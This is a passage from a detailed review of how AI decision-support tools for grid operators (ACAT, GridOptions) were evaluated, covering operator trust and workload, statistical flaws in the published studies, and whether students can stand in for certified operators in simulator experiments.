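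To prove disuse, the researchers would need to show that the participant rejected advice that was better than his own solution. They did not set out to do this, and chose to evaluate ACAT's recommendations only as far as that helped explain his behaviour. They could still carry out each recommendation on the simulated grid, calculate both penalties, and compare the results with what he did and how much he trusted the tool in that scenario. A trust rating of 2 out of 5 would be too low if the advice was excellent, but may be too high if the advice would have cut off customers unnecessarily.

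He also told the researchers that he hadn't seen enough of ACAT to know how reliable it was. Someone in that position should be cautious, particularly when a mistake could cause a blackout, so his distrust could have been sensible even in scenarios where the advice was good.

### An analysis that does not match its data

Wenskovitch and colleagues tested the completion times with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. They divided the trials into six groups by difficulty and by whether ACAT was available. Neither ACAT (*p* = 0.69) nor difficulty (*p* = 0.06) had a statistically significant effect at the usual threshold of 0.05.

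The analysis appears to include a trial that the researchers did not report. Estimating an average for each of the six groups uses six degrees of freedom, and the analysis has 12 left, which implies 18 trials. The published table of completion times has only 17, made up of seven pairs and three reruns.

The discrepancy in the variation within the six groups is bigger. The squared differences between the published times and their group averages add up to about 791,000, but the analysis gives 569,000. An eighteenth trial could only have increased the total, so it can't explain the lower figure. The researchers must have used different times for some trials or sorted the scenarios differently. They offer the raw data on request, so another researcher could probably find the cause.

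Even a corrected analysis would show little. The test assumes that the trials are independent, but they all came from one man who was learning as he went. It also had little chance of detecting a moderate effect. Trials typically lasted about ten minutes, and given the variation the researchers report, the average times would have had to differ by nearly four minutes for the difference to be statistically significant. The *p*-value of 0.69 is therefore poor evidence that ACAT made no difference to his speed, and no evidence about other operators.

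### Two accounts of the same trial

Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues (2022) gave a shorter account of the trial in a conference paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance*. They counted the participant's actions and how often he evaluated a solution, and found no significant difference between working with ACAT and without it. They did not mention the NASA-TLX or report the two penalties.

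They also refer to six scenarios, while the longer paper has seven. "Six" is probably a mistake, because they say that trust in ACAT was lower on every construct in five of the six but then describe two exceptions, which makes seven.

The conference paper presents heart-rate variability (HRV) as an average over time. The typical variation between heartbeats started at 35 to 50 milliseconds and fell between the third and fifth minutes both with and without ACAT, though slightly earlier with it. The researchers suggest that finishing quickly prevented a heavy workload, but a light workload could equally explain the quick finishes, because easy problems take less time and effort. Seven of the 17 published times are under five minutes, so after that point the average includes only the longer trials.

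It is also unclear whether the later results come from the same man. Both 2022 papers describe one participant. The manual and the 2023 paper mention staff and participants in the plural, though the manual describes the same September 2021 study. The 2023 percentages seem to come from a very small set of scenarios, since four out of seven is 57% and five out of six is 83%. The three papers can't be assumed to be independent tests of ACAT.

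### Faults the developers could fix

One participant was enough to find several problems that would affect almost anyone using the tool.

- **ACAT identified places by bus number.** Operators know substations by name, so they would have to translate each recommendation before acting on it. The developers could add the names easily, since the manual already lists them beside the numbers.
- **It recommended load shedding too readily.** The developers could make it try cheaper remedies first and follow the limits in the manual.
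- **It left out common remedies.** Adding line switching and idle power stations would be harder, because switching a line changes the grid's layout and ACAT had learned only one layout.
- **It gave too little supporting information.** When it recommended shedding load, for example, it did not show reactive power, which operators need to know because it affects voltage.

One emergency procedure in the manual shows why the first fault is dangerous. Anderson and colleagues tell the operator to shed load at a substation called KYGERC and give its number as bus 11. Elsewhere in the manual, KYGERC is bus 116, and bus 11 is a substation in a different region. An operator who went by the number instead of the name would cut off the wrong customers and leave the emergency unsolved.

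The participant's background as an engineer makes his complaint about bus numbers more convincing. Anderson and colleagues note that operations engineers tend to think in terms of buses, while operators think in terms of substations. If the numbers slowed an engineer, they would probably slow a certified operator even more.

His questionnaire answers point to another problem. He gave an average of 2.57 to the statement that he knew how to use ACAT to make decisions, but only 1.86 to the statement that he understood how it would help him make them. A clearer explanation of the neural network would not help much if he saw no benefit in using ACAT. The researchers similarly suggest improving the tool's performance as well as its transparency.

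*Operator Training and Human Factors in the EIOC* (Fallon, 2026) reviews the laboratory's more recent work with operators but does not mention a second trial of ACAT. Four utilities have sent operators for training, with credit towards their NERC certificates as an incentive. For its current courses, the laboratory plans to log the sequence of displays that operators open after an event and compare it with an ideal one.

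Fallon also describes training in which people study examples that a machine-learning tool has classified correctly and incorrectly, to learn when it tends to fail. Such training could have given ACAT's participant the experience he said he lacked. With enough examples of ACAT's good and bad advice, he could have judged when to follow it, and his trust ratings would have been much easier to interpret.

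## What did the test with all eight users of a deployed tool find?

All eight senior operators who used GridOptions at TenneT could navigate it, although half needed some help. The three who rated its workload gave it the lowest possible score. Trust was moderate. Viebahn and colleagues could not find out whether operators would reject a bad strategy, because the test didn't include one.

### How GridOptions builds its options

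GridOptions relieves congestion by rerouting power. At a substation, lines connect to thick conductors called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins two busbars. If operators open the coupler and divide the lines between the two busbars, power takes different routes, which may reduce the load on an overloaded line. This is much cheaper than paying a power station to change its output, but there are a huge number of possible layouts. *GridOptions Tool* (Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, 2024) describes a first version that covers only nine substations, in a part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid where solar parks have created new flow patterns.

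The software plans a whole day at a time:

1. It calculates the flows for every permitted layout at each point in the day, both with all equipment working and with each item failed in turn. A fast approximation makes this feasible.
2. It discards layouts that would overload something and favours those that stay safe for many hours.
3. It strings the remaining layouts together into strategies, which specify a layout for every part of the day. A good strategy keeps loading low, both normally and after a failure. It also involves few switching times, few open couplers and small changes from one layout to the next. The software repeats the search with many different weightings of these five objectives.
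4. It groups similar strategies, picks a few from each group and runs a full contingency analysis on the 20 to 30 that are left.

A table shows the operator the highest loading, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers for each strategy and hour. Yellow and red cells mark values above a warning threshold. These figures are what the developers mean by evidence for and against each option. For example, one strategy might keep every line below 85% of its limit but require switching at four substations, while another might let a line reach 98% but require only one change, in the morning. An operator who knows that a crew is working at one of the four substations might prefer the second strategy.

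Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report that fairly simple strategies can often cut the loading of congested lines by 10–20%. In the first deployment, the tool tested a fixed shortlist of strategies against each day's forecast, and the developers planned to revise the list about once a month after discussing it with operators. They did not provide a new set every day because the calculations took too long and operators would have had to study each unfamiliar strategy before they could safely use it.

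That decision may explain part of the low workload score. If the shortlist was still in use during the evaluation, operators were choosing among strategies they already knew. In the recordings, operators sometimes skipped the substation drawings when they already knew which switches to change, which fits this explanation.

### Two rounds of sessions

In the first round of control-room sessions, all eight operators filled in a questionnaire about trust and acceptance. They also did a cognitive walkthrough, a usability test in which the researchers set small sub-tasks and know the correct action for each. The researchers noted whether each operator completed each of the 11 sub-tasks unaided, needed help or failed.

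None of the eight operators failed a sub-task, and four completed everything without help. Two asked a question about the substation drawings near the end, and the other two needed help more often.

Three operators took part in the second round, two who had excelled in the walkthrough and one who had done less well. They carried out a few broader tasks however they liked while the researchers recorded them, then rated the tool's workload and usability.

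| Measure | Score out of 100, with spread | Operators | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 69.2 ± 2.0 | 8 | Questionnaire written for this study |
| Task success | 90 ± 6.1 | 8 | 11 guided sub-tasks |
| Usability | 91.7 ± 0.5 | 3 | System Usability Scale |
| Workload | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 3 | NASA-TLX |
| Design accuracy | 100 | 3 | Recorded steps compared with the intended ones |
| Consistency across users | 99.3 | 3 | Recorded steps compared between operators |

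Task success here means being able to operate the software. An operator could open every table correctly, score 100 and still choose a poor strategy. The score shows the developers that the substation drawings need work, but it does not measure the operators' decisions.

### What went into the trust score

Viebahn and colleagues adapted their questionnaire from Madsen and Gregor's trust scale. They asked about operators' confidence in AI decision-support tools generally, their familiarity with such tools and their willingness to use one every day. The operators were unfamiliar with AI tools but positive about their potential. They disagreed about how much transparency they needed and were neutral about relying on AI.

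The score of 69.2 is hard to interpret because it combines all of this. An operator who had never used another AI tool would score low on familiarity even if he trusted GridOptions completely. After a year of using it, he would score higher, so his "trust" would seem to have grown even if his opinion of the tool had not changed. A utility would learn more from the neutral answers about relying on AI than from the total, which doesn't show them.

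### A workload of zero

A score of zero is very unusual for planning how to keep a high-voltage grid within its limits. The three operators each rated six ten-point scales, giving 18 ratings. The average of 0.0 means that all three chose the most favourable answer every time, because a single rating one step above the minimum would have raised it to 0.6. In their text, the researchers describe the ratings only as "very low" for demands and "very high" for performance.

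One possible reason is that the operators rated the software rather than the job. NASA-TLX normally asks how demanding a task was, but Viebahn and colleagues write that respondents "rate the system" on each scale. An experienced operator could feel that opening a few tables took no effort, even if deciding what to do about the congestion took a lot. The tasks may also have been too easy, or the operators may have wanted to be kind to a colleague's project.

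Whatever the reason, the workload score is at the bottom of the scale, which researchers call a floor effect. If TenneT released a new version that took half as much effort to use, it would also score zero, and the improvement would not show. The researchers offer their results as a baseline for comparing future tools, but the workload score can only show that a later tool is worse. It also cannot show whether the operator who had struggled in the walkthrough found the tool harder than the other two did.

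Scores at the top of a scale have the same problem, called a ceiling effect. Four of the eight operators had perfect task success, so the walkthrough could not distinguish operators who had just mastered the tool from those who could teach it. Harder tasks would help with both problems, and the researchers could create them by adding a time limit or having operators plan for several congested areas while answering the phone.

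### Two spreads that are too small

The spread of 0.5 for usability cannot be right as printed. The System Usability Scale has ten statements, and each answer earns between 0 and 4 points. Researchers add up the points and multiply by 2.5 to get a score out of 100, so each person's score must be a multiple of 2.5, such as 90 or 92.5.

For three operators to average 91.7, their scores must add up to 275. The closest possible scores are 90, 92.5 and 92.5, which have a standard deviation of 1.2, or 1.4 with the sample formula. Before being multiplied by 2.5, those scores would be 36, 37 and 37, with a standard deviation of 0.47. That rounds to 0.5, so the researchers probably converted the average to the 100-point scale but forgot to convert the standard deviation.

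The task-success figures have a similar problem. If the four operators who made no mistakes scored 100 and the average was 90, the other four must have averaged 80. Even if those four all scored exactly 80, every operator would be 10 points from the average, so the standard deviation should be at least 10, but the reported figure is 6.1. A flawless walkthrough may have scored less than 100, or the researchers may have calculated the spread differently from how they describe it.

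Neither error changes the averages, and a slightly larger spread in usability hardly matters. The trust score is more of a concern because, if its spread of 2.0 is also on the wrong scale, the eight operators may have differed much more than the table suggests. A utility would want to know whether all operators trust a tool moderately or half trust it completely and half barely trust it.

On usability, operators rated almost everything about the tool highly, but gave only 3 or 4 out of 5 for how well integrated it was.

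### Is it good that everyone took the same steps?

The researchers invented the two remaining measures for this study. They used the Joint Control Framework, a method of drawing work as a timeline of what people perceive, decide and do. Each step also has a level, from physical equipment at the bottom to the overall view of the situation at the top. From the recordings, the researchers identified a sequence of 20 steps, in which operators opened the tool, looked for overloaded hours, compared strategies, examined the best one in detail and read which switches to change.

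*Design accuracy* is how closely this sequence matches the one the designers intended. *Consistency across users* is how closely the operators match each other. Both scores are 100 minus a standard deviation, with the 20-step sequence as the reference.

The formula makes high scores very likely. The researchers do not give the unit of the standard deviation, but if they counted how many levels a step was from the reference, no step could be more than six away, because their table uses seven levels. Three operators who behaved as differently as possible would then still score at least 94, so a consistency of 99.3 would be much less remarkable than it sounds. The share of steps that all three operators took would be easier to understand.

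The perfect design accuracy is also weaker evidence than it seems, because people who already know what users did can easily believe that they expected it. The researchers derived the 20-step sequence from the recordings, and they do not report writing down the intended sequence beforehand.

Consistency is good if the shared route is good. If three operators all read the same table and skip the same drawing, they will all miss the same mistake in the drawing. When a tool gives poor advice, a utility would hope that at least one operator leaves the usual route and starts checking.

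### What testing everyone settles

Viebahn and colleagues tested the whole group, so they did not have to estimate its trust or task success from a sample, as most studies do. Statisticians account for this by multiplying the usual standard error by √((*N* − *n*)/(*N* − 1)), where *N* is the size of the group and *n* is the number tested. With all eight users tested, the standard error is zero. Apart from any mistakes in measurement, 69.2 is the average of what TenneT's users answered on those days.

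This does not apply to workload and usability. With three people out of eight, the multiplier is 0.85, so the uncertainty is nearly as large as in an ordinary small sample. The formula also assumes the researchers chose the three at random, which they did not.

Even the trust score is exact only for those eight people at that time. TenneT presumably also wants to know how future users will feel, or how the same operators will feel after the tool has failed once. The eight operators are only a small sample for answering those questions. The researchers suggest that a higher workload or a more stressful situation might give different results.

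The scores are even less informative about other tools and control rooms. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues involved operators throughout development, so the participants were rating a tool built around their own requests. Other tools may suit their operators less well. NESO, which runs Britain's electricity system, compared tools that search for better grid layouts and found their user interfaces underdeveloped for control rooms.

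It would also help if outsiders repeated the evaluation. Viebahn, who works for TenneT, was the lead author of both the paper on the tool's design and the paper evaluating it. Another author, Lundberg, had helped create the Joint Control Framework.

### Why over-reliance could not appear

Viebahn and colleagues suggest including poor advice in a future test, which could reveal over-reliance. They do not report which strategies the operators chose in the free tasks of this test. The recorded sequence ends when the operator reads the switching instructions, before anyone decides whether to carry them out.

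Yet the same paper repeats the claim by Leyli-abadi and colleagues that GridOptions mitigates over-reliance and under-reliance. *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support* (Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos, 2026) repeats it too. Viebahn is an author of all three papers, and none reports a measurement of reliance.

The argument behind the claim is sensible, because people can accept a single recommendation without thinking but have to compare several options. An operator who looks at the loading figures for six strategies may well notice that one makes little sense.

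But comparing options reveals a mistake only if it affects some of them more than others. GridOptions calculates every strategy from the same forecast and the same model of the grid. If the forecast leaves out a power station, the figures for all the strategies will be wrong, and the operator could compare them carefully without noticing. He would have to look outside the tool to find the mistake, but none of the 20 recorded steps involves checking another system or deciding that no strategy is good enough.

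### An overload that the forecast missed

A forecast error of this kind occurred while a researcher was observing a TenneT control room. *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes the two half-shifts of observation. Koster observed eight operators and spoke to four of them, two senior and two regular. These eight were not the same group as the eight in the evaluation, who were all senior operators. TenneT did not allow photographs, so Koster took notes and made sketches by hand.

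During the observation, the load on one part of the grid rose to 110% of its limit. The operator checked the forecast, which showed no congestion there. When the load reached 120%, he simulated two ways of rerouting the power, but neither solved the problem. Asking power stations to reduce their output would have taken too long, so he isolated a section of the grid. This removed the overload but left the system unable to withstand another failure. He then arranged for two producers to cut their output and looked for the cause. The cause was a plant that had declared an output of zero but was producing 70 megawatts.

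GridOptions does not appear in Koster's account of this event. It gets its data from the forecasting software that had missed the problem, so it would probably have shown the operator nothing to solve. Koster lists it as one of many tools in the room and describes it as at an early stage of development. Operators compared its suggestions with their own judgement.

Koster found that checking forecasts against live measurements across separate systems took a great deal of time and mental effort. Operators may find GridOptions effortless to use and still have to do most of this checking, so its workload score may not reflect their overall workload. The remaining work may also explain why they gave the tool a lower mark for integration.

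### Towards two-way cooperation

TenneT's next project aimed to let operators guide the software's search. At present, operators can only look through the strategies GridOptions offers. Koster and colleagues designed a version in which the operator can fix the layout of one substation, limit the search to a region or ask for an answer within five minutes, and the software then searches again.

They propose a different form of cooperation for each timescale. In an emergency, the operator narrows the search and the software quickly finds one plan. For problems later the same day, the operator and the software build a series of plans together, each adding further action in case congestion gets worse. For the next day, when forecasts may disagree, they look for a plan that would work under more than one forecast.

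The design was based on the control-room observations, but no operators tested it because, according to Koster, staff shortages made that impractical. Two experts reviewed the mock-up in hour-long online sessions, one a control-room researcher at TenneT and the other the lead engineer of the existing tool. They thought the design was feasible and liked being able to watch how changing forecasts affected a plan. The engineer also questioned how much control operators needed, since the software should ideally do the job alone once it had the right limits. Neither the thesis nor the later paper reports scores for trust, workload or reliance.

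AI4REALNET, the European research project behind this work, plans to collect such scores. According to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*, a summary from the EU's research information service, the project had defined 62 performance indicators and 12 scenarios by September 2025. It also had procedures for measuring trust and workload, but the summary includes no results from operators.

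TenneT does not appear to have published figures for 2026 on how often operators open GridOptions or use its strategies. The software around the tool has since changed. IT Brief UK's *TenneT Netherlands deploys ReFlow for faster grid checks* (2026) reports that a new in-house platform has made standard security checks at least ten times faster. If operators can now test their own ideas much more quickly, they may need GridOptions less, or they may find its suggestions easier to check.

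TenneT could use records of ordinary work, without taking anyone off shift, to see how often operators followed the tool and whether they abandoned a strategy once the forecast behind it turned out to be wrong. For each day with predicted congestion, it could log the strategies on offer, the one the operator selected and the switching actually carried out. Koster's design already includes a panel where operators adopt a plan and follow its performance as new forecasts arrive.

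## Can students stand in for certified operators?

Students can help researchers find out which of two displays is easier to read or where an interface confuses people, but they can't show how fast certified operators would work, how many mistakes operators would make or how far they would rely on a tool's advice. Even a comparison of two displays carries over to operators only if the better display helps both groups for the same reason, and researchers can't confirm that by testing more students.

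### What students showed about grid displays

In the early 2000s, engineers and psychologists at the University of Illinois tested new ways of drawing a power grid on screen. *Human Factors Analysis of Power System Visualizations*, by Overbye, Wiegmann and colleagues, describes an early experiment that compared tables, network diagrams with numbers, and diagrams with colour contours, which shade areas of low voltage as a weather map shades rain. Four later experiments, all with students from the university's power-systems classes, used larger grids or new kinds of display.

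| Experiment | Students | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage contours (2003) | 43 | Find the lowest voltage, then switch capacitors until every voltage is acceptable | Contours made finding faster but correcting slower |
| Animated power flows (2005) | 88 | Clear overloaded lines by changing generators' output | Moving arrows were fastest when several lines were overloaded |
| Animated power sales (2005) | 49 | Find the buyer and seller, then a path between them | Moving arrows made finding faster but had no clear effect on choosing a path |
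| Three-dimensional generators (2006) | 52 | Clear overloaded lines by changing generators' output | 14.8 seconds with 3D, 18.8 with flat bars, 20.7 with figures |

Overbye, Wiegmann and colleagues ran the 43-student experiment in *Human Factors Aspects of Power System Voltage Contour Visualizations* (2003) on a version of the 118-bus grid that PNNL later used for ACAT. They randomly assigned students to see voltages as numbers, contours or both, and gave everyone four practice problems followed by the same 26 test problems. When many voltages were low, students with contours found the worst one in less than half the time taken by students with numbers.

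In six of the 26 problems, the contours covered the capacitor symbols that students had to click. Students with figures were still faster in the other 20, perhaps partly because the contour displays took a quarter of a second longer to redraw after each action. Overbye and colleagues point out that operators usually do their switching on a separate diagram of one substation, which need not show contours, so this drawback might not matter in a control room.

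The students were beginners. Their average age was 21, and they had taken or were taking an average of 1.56 power-systems classes, according to *Human Factors Aspects of Power System Voltage Visualizations*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Wiegmann, Rich and colleagues. That account nevertheless describes the experiment as a test of "the ability of operators" to detect and solve violations, while the 2003 article calls the students participants.

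Professionals have had more trouble with contours. *Reevaluating Contour Visualizations for Power Systems Data* (2023) tested 30 research engineers who work on power systems. It reports that contour maps hid extreme values, made it harder to identify voltages outside the normal range and left the engineers less confident than separate symbols for each bus did. The student result is therefore a risky basis for telling a utility that contours help. The two studies don't prove that professionals and students read contours differently, though, because the Illinois students compared contours with numbers and had a different task.

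In the animation experiments in *Human Factor Aspects of Power System Flow Animation*, Wiegmann, Essenberg and colleagues (2005) also found that a display's effect on workload could depend on what else was on the screen. Students without pie charts showing how heavily each line was loaded gave moving arrows the highest NASA-TLX workload and plain figures the lowest, while students with the charts gave moving arrows the lowest. The charts also reduced the number of adjustments per problem that made an overload worse, from 3.09 to 1.69.

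The clearest advantage for a new display came from the experiment in *Human Factors Aspects of Three-Dimensional Visualization of Power System Information* (Wiegmann, Overbye and colleagues, 2006). Students with 3D generators needed 28% less time than those with figures, but the experiment found no difference in workload. A drawing fault may have exaggerated the gap between 3D and flat bars, because the flat bars still showed a little spare capacity when a generator was at its maximum.

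None of these four experiments included a certified operator. Wiegmann and colleagues asked in 2005 for further tests with both students and practising operators.

### Twenty reactor operators and twenty students

Researchers have compared students with professional operators directly in nuclear power. *Human Unimodel for Nuclear Technology to Enhance Reliability (HUNTER) Demonstration* (Park, Boring and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment for Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, with 20 professional reactor operators from Korean plants and 20 nuclear-engineering students from Chosun University. All but one of the operators held a current licence, and the other had 14 years' experience.

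The students and operators all used Rancor Microworld, a simplified nuclear plant that one person can run from a single screen, and followed printed procedures. Students trained for about three hours and operators for two. Each person then ran three routine scenarios, such as starting the reactor, and three with a fault, such as a failed pump. The researchers took six kinds of measurement.

| Measure | Students | Operators | Statistically significant difference? |
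|---|---|---|---|
| Workload, on a scale developed for pilots | 4.15 | 3.12 | Yes |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 18.2 | 20.2 | Yes |
| Errors per 1,000 tasks | 9 | 6 | Yes |
| Seconds per task | 5.1 | 4.8 | No |
| Times the eyes settled on a spot, per task | 4.6 | 4.5 | No |
| Control actions per task | 0.36 | 0.36 | No |

Students found the work harder than certified operators did, felt less aware of the plant's state and made 50% more errors. They also blinked more often, but blink rate was only weakly related to the other results.

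The two groups had similar average times overall, but their times differed by type of scenario. In routine scenarios, operators took 6.2 seconds per task and students 5.6. In the fault scenarios, the averages that Park and colleagues report imply about 3.4 seconds for operators and 4.7 for students. Which group appeared faster would therefore have depended on whether a researcher tested only routine work or only faults. Both groups worked faster in the fault scenarios, but operators saved 2.8 seconds per task and students only 0.8, so testing only students would have shown the direction of the operators' change but less than a third of its size.

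Workload ratings and errors were also related differently in the two groups. Students who reported a heavier workload tended to make more errors (a correlation of 0.49), but among operators the link was weak and not statistically significant (0.17). If a new tool lowered students' workload ratings, we might therefore expect them to make fewer errors, but we would have much less reason to expect the same of operators. The difference between the groups is less certain than it looks, because each correlation rests on 120 runs by only 20 people, and six runs by the same person are not independent. Operators also made so few errors that workload ratings had little variation to predict.

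### How far practice closes the gap

A student who does badly on the first day may just need more practice. In *An Experimental Investigation of Students' Learning Effects*, Yang, Boring and colleagues (2023) had 16 students from the same department use Rancor four times, about two weeks apart, with four scenarios each time. They compared the students' results with those of the 20 operators.

| Measure | 1st session | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | Operators |
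|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per 1,000 tasks | 23.6 | 12.5 | 7.5 | 6.7 | 5.9 |
| Seconds per task | 9.2 | 8.2 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 4.8 |
| Workload | 2.9 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| Self-rated situation awareness | 28.9 | 30.3 | 29.2 | 33.6 | 20.2 |

By the fourth session, students were nearly as accurate as operators but still took about a third longer. Yang and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy from the second session onwards. But students made more than twice as many errors as operators in that second session, so the test was too weak to establish that the groups were equally accurate.

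The comparison also favours the students because they had run 16 scenarios on Rancor by the end, while the operators had run six after two hours' training. The operators would probably have improved with more practice too.

In the earlier experiment students rated their own awareness slightly lower than operators rated theirs, but in this one they rated it much higher. Yang and colleagues suggest that these students were overconfident. That may be right, but it does not explain why students from the same department, using the same simulator and questionnaire, were not overconfident before. The two groups of students also differed in accuracy. In their first session, the 16 students in this experiment made 23.6 errors per 1,000 tasks, compared with 9 for the 20 students in the earlier one. That gap is much larger than the one between students and operators. Because student groups can differ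 this much, researchers cannot simply correct students' results by a fixed amount.

Students can also imitate reactor operators on Rancor more easily than they can imitate grid operators. Park and colleagues counted departures from the procedure as errors, so a student who followed the instructions carefully would score well. Grid operators often have to find the remedy themselves, and their knowledge of the local grid should matter more. The gap between students and certified grid operators could well be wider than the gap between students and reactor operators on Rancor.

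### "Equal but different"

Researchers at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) try to make up for the gap between novices and experts by simplifying a control-room task until it demands about as much from a novice as the original demands from an expert. Similarly, a beginner lifting 20 kilograms may strain as hard as a trained weightlifter lifting 60. The researchers call this method "equal but different". According to *Developing Methodology for Experimentation Using a Nuclear Power Plant Simulator*, the people, emergency procedures and control panels all differ from those in a real plant, but in controlled ways meant to keep the demand the same.

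In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, Watkins, Grasso and colleagues describe how the researchers chose tasks that novices can learn to do well, such as checking the state of a control, watching a gauge for a change, and opening or closing a valve, and then reduced the number of controls on the panels by 43%. Watkins and colleagues say that novices' workload resembles operators' on tasks that need only practised skills or applying a rule. They do not extend this to problems that require reasoning from knowledge of the plant.

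In *Novices as Models of Expert Operators*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues (2022) compared the workload of 71 students and 18 expert operators who did the same 12 steps on the same type of touchscreen simulator. About 58% of the students' overall NASA-TLX ratings were low and 8% were high, compared with 61% and 6% for the operators. The students' percentages are approximate because the paper lists 74 overall ratings for the 71 students. Heart and brain measurements showed no significant difference either.

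Another 30 experts worked through a longer emergency procedure on a full-size simulator with traditional controls, and 40% of them gave high ratings. So the two expert groups differed from each other far more than the students differed from the experts who used the same equipment.

Lin and colleagues conclude that their results validate the method. The ratings are similar, but the lack of a significant difference is weaker evidence than they suggest. If ratings within each group had a standard deviation of 20 points, a comparison of 71 people with 18 would miss a true difference of ten points about half the time. A better test would set the largest acceptable difference in advance, perhaps five points, and check whether the data rule out anything larger. The operators did report significantly lower demands than the students on three scales of a more detailed workload questionnaire.

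Students and operators can also report equal workload for different reasons, so matching their workload doesn't ensure that a new tool will help them equally. A student may be working hard to find the right switch, while an operator is thinking about what will happen after pressing it. A tool that highlights the switch would then help the student a great deal and the operator hardly at all, even if both had rated the original task at 50.

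### When a result carries over

Students don't have to match operators' scores for an experiment to be useful. To learn that display A beats display B, and by how much, researchers only need the difference between the displays to be the same in both groups:

students' score with A − students' score with B = operators' score with A − operators' score with B

Suppose researchers time students clearing an overload with numbers alone and with a coloured map. The students' results would be compatible with either of two results for operators.

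| Group | Figures | Coloured map | Effect of the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 60 seconds | 45 seconds | 15 seconds faster |
| Operators, if the effect carries over | 40 seconds | 25 seconds | 15 seconds faster |
| Operators, if the effect reverses | 40 seconds | 45 seconds | 5 seconds slower |

In the first case, operators are 20 seconds faster than students with either display, and the map saves both groups the same amount of time. A utility that bought the map because of the student experiment would have made a good choice. In the other case, operators already know where everything is, and the map's colours cover figures they are used to reading, so buying the map would have slowed the control room down.

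The student results are the same in both cases. Testing 400 students instead of 40 would estimate the 15 seconds more precisely, but it would not show which row of the table describes operators.

A utility that only wants to choose the better display doesn't need students' times to match operators' exactly. If the map cut everyone's time by a quarter, operators would go from 40 seconds to 30. The student experiment would overestimate the seconds operators save but still show which display is better.

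The reason a display worked for students can help us judge whether it will work for operators. Overbye and colleagues think contours worked partly because people notice a patch of colour before they compare any numbers. Operators would probably also find the patch quickly, since their vision works the same way. The benefit of moving arrows is less likely to carry over in full. Wiegmann and colleagues think the arrows helped because students who were shown numbers instead had to work out which way power was flowing, sometimes by changing a generator and seeing what happened. An operator who has run the same grid for ten years usually knows which way the power flows, so the arrows would save less work.

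The same reasoning applies to errors. In the 3D experiment, students with the flat displays often tried to raise the output of generators that were already at their maximum, and the three students in the Texas eye-tracking study made a similar mistake. Certified operators may know their generators' limits too well to do this often. A display that prevents the mistake would still be worth having, but it could help students much more than it helps operators.

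Workload rankings can reverse. Adding pie charts turned moving arrows from the most demanding display into the least demanding. Even experts' results may not carry over between simulators. In *Experimental Analysis of the Effects of Simulator Complexity on Human Performance*, Yang, Park and colleagues (2021) found that operators using Rancor rated routine work slightly more demanding than faults (3.20 against 3.03), while operators using a more detailed simulator rated faults far more demanding (4.00 against 2.25).

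### Why trust is harder to study with students

People can perform equally well while relying on a tool quite differently. Anna, the imaginary operator who accepted all 20 of a tool's recommendations, made 16 right decisions because 16 of the recommendations were right. Another operator might reject the four wrong recommendations and find a better answer each time, but also reject four of the right ones and do something worse. He would make 16 right decisions too, but he needs to rely on the tool more, whereas Anna needs to question it more.

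If students behaved like Anna and operators behaved like him, an experiment on students could lead developers to make the tool worse for operators. A warning beside each recommendation might persuade both groups to reject more advice. Students would then catch some of the wrong recommendations, and the researchers would report that the warning improved reliance. Operators would already be catching all four wrong recommendations without the warning, so it could only make them reject more good advice.

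One reason to expect students and operators to differ in this way is that students don't know local procedures. Suppose a tool recommends cutting off customers when the predicted voltage is only slightly too low. The manual for the 118-bus test grid forbids this, and an operator used to working under such a rule would reject the advice. A student who has never seen the manual might accept it, and researchers could mistake this lack of knowledge for excessive trust. Researchers can teach students the rule beforehand, but it is much harder to teach them everything else an operator might use to judge advice, such as which power station is slow to respond on cold mornings.

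Students also have little or no experience of being disappointed by control-room tools. Such experience contributed to the Nordic operators' hesitation about automation, whereas students would judge a new tool mainly from the researcher's introduction. Watkins and colleagues found in experiments with automated procedures in a simulated nuclear plant that people's general trust in automation, measured before the task, predicted how they used and judged the system. Researchers could let students see a tool fail during training, but a failure in a practice session is unlikely to leave the same impression as one during a storm.

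Personal accountability is the hardest difference between students and operators to remove. A student who accepts bad advice gets a lower score, while an operator may have to explain a blackout to an employer and a regulator. Accountability could make operators check advice more carefully, but it could also make them follow it more often, because "I did what the system recommended" may be easier to defend than a personal judgement that turned out badly. Researchers therefore can't correct for it by assuming that operators are more cautious.

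Lin and colleagues argue that students may represent the next generation of operators better than current operators do, and suggest using students to study automation too. They may be right about the long term, particularly for control rooms that nobody has worked in yet. But part of their argument is that future operators will probably have a different attitude to technology. If so, students are a poor guide to how much current operators will trust a tool.

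### What students are good for

The four main Illinois experiments had 232 student places, although some students took part more than once. With that many, researchers could assign students to displays at random, give them all the same training and problems, and find differences that could not be detected with seven or eight operators. They could also ask students to do an hour of dull, repetitive trials, which would be a poor use of an operator's day off.

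Students' inexperience can be an advantage when a study tests a new display. An operator who has read figures from the same diagram for 15 years will probably do badly with a new display at first, however good it is. Students don't have that habit, so they can show how well people use the display when they learn it from scratch. A utility would still need to find out how long its own staff take to adjust.

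Students are also good at exposing badly designed controls. In a re-analysis of its experiments, the NRC found that both students and operators needed repeated attempts to carry out some actions. A button that is too small or a command that is hard to find in a menu is likely to trouble both groups, so a developer can use tests with students to find and fix such problems before any operator sees the tool.

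Researchers can use students to pilot a trust study. The pilot can show whether the instructions make sense, whether the log records every recommendation and response, and whether the workload scale can distinguish between low levels of workload. Students can also try out the seeded errors. If every student notices a wrong recommendation, it is probably too obvious to use with operators. If no student notices it, the researchers should keep it for now, because spotting it may require knowledge that only an operator has. An experienced colleague can check that the test includes the clue an operator would need before the certified operators arrive.

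## What do simulators leave out of control-room work?

A good simulator reproduces a grid's behaviour well enough to train operators, but most studies leave out colleagues, interruptions, quiet hours and the knowledge that customers could lose power. These omissions probably make workload scores too low. Their effect on how much operators rely on advice is harder to predict, though a short trial probably understates how readily they would accept a rare piece of bad advice after months of good advice.

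### Three kinds of realism

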